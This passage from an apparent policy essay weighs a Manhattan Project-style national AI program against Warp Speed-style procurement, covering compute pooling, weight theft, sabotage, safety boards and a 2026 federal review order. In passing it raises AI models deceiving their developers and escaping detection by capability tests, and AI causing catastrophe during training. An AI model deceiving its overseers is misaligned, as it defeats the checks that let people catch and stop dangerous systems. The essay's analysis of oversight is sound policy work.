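The clauses work much better for a tool that finds and repairs flaws in software, or for a data center secured against theft by foreign governments. The terms below are illustrative.

| Clause | Flaw-repair tool | Secure data center |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Repairs to 1,000 serious flaws in listed programs | One site with a stated power capacity |
| Price | A fixed sum per accepted repair | A fixed sum for the site |
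| Acceptance test | The repair blocks the attack and the program still works | Government specialists try to steal a dummy model and fail |
| Delivery | Repaired code, ready to install | A finished, staffed site |
| Termination | No payment for repairs that fail or arrive late | No final payment if the site fails by the deadline |

The repair tool satisfies all five clauses. The seller could still game the contract by fixing trivial flaws or training its tool on known answers. To prevent this, the government could set the severity standard itself and test the tool on programs the seller had not seen. The government may already be building some of the expertise to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes an executive order that directs national security officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber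 capabilities. Such a test might show whether a model can find flaws, but testers would also have to check its repairs.

The data center's acceptance test is weaker. A failed attempt to steal the dummy model would show only that one team of specialists couldn't do it with the time and methods it had. The contract could require repeated tests and hold back part of the payment for several years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a related product in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It wants government and industry to build a "fully verifiable data center" and hardware testbeds, and to run prize competitions for verification technology, which would let outsiders check how AI systems are being used.

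### Would public money change anything?

Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccine doses to be made before anyone knew whether they worked, a risk that most firms would not take alone. AI companies already take a similar risk when they build data centers for models they have not yet trained. Investors are projected to spend nearly $600 billion in the United States in 2026, a rate that would match the value of Pfizer's first order in little more than a day.

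The historian Adam Tooze considers this the main difference from the bomb. In his *Financial Times* column of October 2026, he argues that AI grew out of the private sector, from the technical and commercial logic of search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash and later raised money on Wall Street. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) also cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The government could have ended the bomb project by cancelling its order, but an AI company that lost a government order could keep selling to other customers.

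Investors could still pull back, and a large government order might then keep development going. But the government would be rescuing an industry rather than creating a product that the market had neglected. It has a better case for buying things that benefit many people who would not pay for them. One example is protection against model theft, because a company whose model is stolen bears only part of the harm to the country. Another is repairs to the free software that businesses depend on, much of which has no owner who can afford the work.

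The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, met with leaders of Operation Warp Speed and vaccine company representatives in 2022 to work out when the approach could be repeated. Robertson (2023) lists the resulting conditions in *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over*. The challenge should be self-evidently important and urgent, the fundamental research should already exist, and the goal should be to develop that research for a specific use at scale. He also suggests a technology readiness level of at least 5 on the standard nine-point scale, which roughly means engineers have tested the main components together in realistic conditions.

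AGI fits this list poorly. Many people agree that it is important, but they disagree about whether it is more urgent to build it or to slow it down. Much of the research exists, though nobody can say how much is missing. By definition, AGI has no specific use, and engineers cannot rate its readiness because they cannot identify the product. The repair tool fits better. It has a specific use, and AI systems already find and fix flaws in real software, though fewer people would call the need for it a national emergency.

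Robertson adds that the government can use parts of the Warp Speed approach separately, such as coordinating agencies or backing several methods at once. It could do either for AGI research without ordering a product.

### A threshold without a final version

A product can be worth ordering even if better versions will follow, as they did after the first atomic bombs. Tooze notes that nuclear weapons became a threat to humanity as a whole only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Automated AI research could be a similar threshold, because a system that speeds up AI research helps to build its own successor. Cotra calculates that, by naive extrapolation, the recent acceleration at Anthropic would lead to superintelligence within a year if it compounds. A country that crossed the threshold a few months early might then gain a lasting lead.

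This is a strong argument for watching for the threshold and preparing rules that take effect when a company reaches it. Officials may need to look carefully, because participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop warned that AIR-10 would lack attention-grabbing features. A warning threshold can be less exact than a payment clause, since officials can set it low and act early.

If progress compounds, the first system that crosses the threshold will soon be out of date, while the developer keeps the staff, computing power and methods that produce the next one. This weakens the argument for buying that first system. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a similar problem for weapons, in a scenario where AI produces a century's worth of progress in military science every decade. By the time the last of the Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed,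 science would already be fifty years past the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service. To benefit from automated research for long, the government would need either access to each new model or control of the research itself.

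## What would each model mean for secrecy, safety and speed?

If the government took control of the research, it could use all the leading companies' chips at once, a level of access it could not easily buy. A Manhattan-style project might gain as much speed from pooling the chips as from public money.

### How much faster could a national project go?

In July 2025, Epoch AI, a group that tracks the computing power behind AI, published an estimate of the largest training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assumed the government would pool the country's AI chips and spend the same share of the economy as earlier crash programs did at their peak. Matching the Manhattan Project's share would require spending about $122 billion a year today, and matching the Apollo program's would require about $244 billion.

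They worked out the size of the run in two ways:

- From the budget: the project spends the Apollo amount each year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. Chips start at the value for money of Nvidia's H100 and improve by 30 percent a year. A 100-day run at 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed then gives about 1.2e29 operations (12 followed by 28 zeros).
- From chip sales: if Nvidia's American sales keep to their trend, the country will have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, enough for roughly 3e29 operations in 100 days.

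Their headline figure, 2e29 FLOP, lies between the two. It is about 500 times the compute of the largest training run up to that point, and they thought a run of that size would come about two years ahead of schedule. A budget at the Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much compute as one at Apollo's share.

Pooling alone would bring progress forward by about a year, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. The Apollo-sized budget roughly matched what Nvidia's American customers were already on course to spend, so the government's main contribution would be to make rivals share their computing power. A program like Operation Warp Speed, which keeps several competitors going, would give up most of the time gained by pooling.

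Making companies share would be hard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act might let the president direct so many chips to one project that nobody else could train a leading model. But experts dispute whether the government could do this without Congress or the courts.

The run would need 7.4 gigawatts at a single site, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find that much, since developers already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2027. But the 7.4-gigawatt figure assumes large gains in efficiency. In the H100 servers of 2025, 27 million chips would draw about 34 gigawatts before cooling. Their power assumptions also include 40 percent utilization, which may be too generous because chips waiting for data still draw a lot of power.

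The date now looks unrealistic. Two of the three years of assumed spending have passed without a government project, and a 100-day run would have to start by late September 2027. The power would also have to be available in one place by then. Berg and Ho suggested expanding a site such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, but the capacities planned there in 2025 were only about 3.4 and 4.5 gigawatts.

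The broader point about pooling still holds, but Berg and Ho acknowledge two limits. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and developers need to run smaller trials before a huge run, which takes time that more money cannot fully make up.

### What would secrecy protect?

Splitting the training run among several sites would ease the power problem but give spies more places to attack. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that theft of the model weights would cancel both a lead and any safety precautions. The thief would have a working copy and would not have to follow the developer's precautions. Without its lead, the developer could no longer take the time it might have planned to spend fixing safety problems. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could protect its weights if they became the top target of Chinese intelligence.

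*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how to secure a national project, drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris point out that theft could even put the leading country behind, because the thief would have the stolen discoveries as well as its own. A country with more chips could still get more work out of the same model. They also warn that guarding the weights is not enough, since one expert can pass on a valuable training method to another in a ten-minute conversation.

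Data centers are also vulnerable to physical attack. A former special forces operator who inspected one described an attack costing under $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion site for six months or more. Simple additions to the site could block the cheapest version of this attack. Such an attack could also lead to theft by forcing the developer to move its work to a less secure site.

Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they redacted many details, so outsiders cannot check their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. The argument about theft does not depend on that claim.

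The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that government control would prevent espionage. Los Alamos had guards, censored mail and strict limits on what most workers could know, but Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, still gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. The Soviet Union needed those four years partly because it had to make its own plutonium. Someone who stole model weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

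A national AI project could not hide its existence either. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted on the question agreed that its energy use would reveal it. Secrecy could still protect the weights and methods, and the government could require that protection in contracts with private companies as well as in its own laboratory.

Harris and Harris accept that vetting and surveillance would slow research and frustrate researchers, many of whom are foreign nationals. Secrecy can also keep out people who might find faults. In September 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. Every extra tester adds some risk of a leak, but the British testers work for a close ally and might notice something the Americans had missed.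 A project could guard its weights closely and still let trusted outsiders test the model and publish what they find.

### Would rivals try to sabotage it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite attack. In their view, if China saw the United States racing for a monopoly on superintelligence, it would expect the Americans either to keep control of the system and be able to dominate China, or to lose control and put everyone in danger. China would have a reason to stop the project in both cases.

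A rival state could sabotage the project. Its spies could tamper with training data, its hackers could disrupt cooling or power, and its missiles could destroy a data center if all else failed. Building the site underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As in nuclear deterrence, each power would hold back because it expected its rivals to disable any bid for dominance.

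Harris and Harris reply that sabotage is just as likely if private companies do the work, because China would fear the system whoever built it and company data centers may be easier targets. I think the deterrence theory has two further problems, which concern attacks and timing.

An open attack on an American data center could start a war between nuclear powers, so China would want to be sure that superintelligence was close before attacking. That would be hard to know, since even the developers have no agreed test for AGI. Destroying the site also would not destroy the model, because developers can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. These reasons make missile strikes look unlikely, but they apply less to quiet sabotage, which could spoil a training run without anyone being certain it had happened.

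Harris and Harris also want the American project to disrupt Chinese AI work from its first day. That would give China a reason to retaliate even before the project produced anything.

A program modeled on Operation Warp Speed would not look much safer to China than one modeled on the Manhattan Project if both had the same goal. The vaccine program alarmed nobody because vaccines are not a threat, and its use of contracts had little to do with it. A government that ordered superintelligence from private companies to gain military dominance would pose the same threat as one that built it itself. Spreading the work among rival companies might make sabotage less worthwhile, since an attacker would have to disable several of them. But the surest way to reduce the threat is to order something other than superintelligence, such as tools for repairing software.

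### Who could refuse a dangerous system?

Operation Warp Speed could overlap development steps and fund vaccines that might fail because the FDA could still refuse a bad vaccine. The Manhattan Project had no such regulator, and its own scientists assessed its most extreme risk, that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction that would burn the atmosphere.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, so the reaction would die out. They still called for more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

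Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 interview with Compton, and the 1946 report contains no such probability. The scientists were right, but nobody outside the project could have stopped the test if they had been wrong.

AI developers have much less basis for calculating their risks. Harris and Harris spoke to 12 current or former researchers at leading labs, who typically estimated the chance of losing control of superintelligence at 10 to 80 percent. These are guesses from a small group, but even 10 percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

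In a centralized project, the power to refuse would have to come from inside the government. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for one:

- Information escalation: technical staff report dangerous capabilities to the leadership at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power and whenever a listed capability appears. They also get protected ways to dissent.
- Pause protocols: work stops at defined risk thresholds, and both staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause. Developers have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.
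- Board oversight: technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems.
- Audit and risk monitoring: internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division: specialists track rival projects and plan for events such as stolen weights, military threats or an internal power grab.
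- A verification project: engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
- An automated research plan: the board limits how far AI systems may speed up research, and the project uses them to improve safety as well as capabilities.

The board matters most because the other features mainly supply information or plans, which a leader in a hurry could ignore. It is the feature most like the FDA, as long as the president cannot replace members who say no.

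A Warp Speed-style program would not automatically have a regulator either. The government could refuse to buy an AI system, but the company could still use it or sell it to someone else. The refusal might also come too late. A vaccine can harm people only after they receive it, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an AI system could cause a catastrophe during training or while the developer uses it internally, so someone would need the power to stop the work before delivery.

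For now, companies mostly make that decision themselves. The leading developers' published safety frameworks generally list capabilities that would trigger a response, such as telling the government or halting development. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that these thresholds were not always well defined. Many of the lab insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed did not expect their leaders to act on signs that a model was deceptive, especially under pressure to release it. The frameworks are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop when a delay could let a competitor take the lead.

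### The White House's confidential review

The Trump administration has created a review process, but it is less strict than the FDA's. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The order, which Trump signed on June 2, set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers who take part give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the process is voluntary, and the government has no authority to block a launch.

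Officials went over the detailed framework with companies in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a closed model within its scope.

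Critics object to both the secrecy and the concentration of power. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and also decides which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded research centers independently check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Her plan would not make the test itself public.

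*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. Although the process is voluntary, companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the government. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Officials may therefore have considerable power to refuse access, with no public standard for using it.

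The government's own testers may also be losing some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even a strict version of the review could miss some dangers, because a test of hacking ability might not show whether a model deceives its developers.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the Manhattan Project framing is one of their neglected problems. She wants the government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race. But she finds the nuclear analogy useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and a few chief executives now decide when to release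 powerful models. A Manhattan-style project could simply move that decision from an executive to the president.

### What would the government pay for?

Payment terms could make it easier or harder for a company to shelve an unsafe model. Suppose a company promised a model to the government under a contract like Pfizer's, with no money until delivery, and then found that the model was unsafe. If it shelved the model, it would lose the whole payment. Under a contract like Moderna's, the company could keep the money for the steps it had finished, and one of those steps could be an honest safety test, paid for whatever the result.

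Either model could therefore favor speed or safety:

| | Designed for speed | Designed for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style project | Pools chips for the largest possible training run, and the project's head decides when to continue | Reserves chips for safety research, and a board can stop training |
| Warp Speed-style program | Pays the first company to reach a set capability, and companies decide when to release | Pays for security and completed safety tests, and a regulator can stop training or release |

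Harris and Harris suggest splitting the costs between private investors and the government. Investors already fund more capable models because they expect a return, and they could continue to. The government would pay for security, oversight and research into controlling AI, which investors have less reason to fund.
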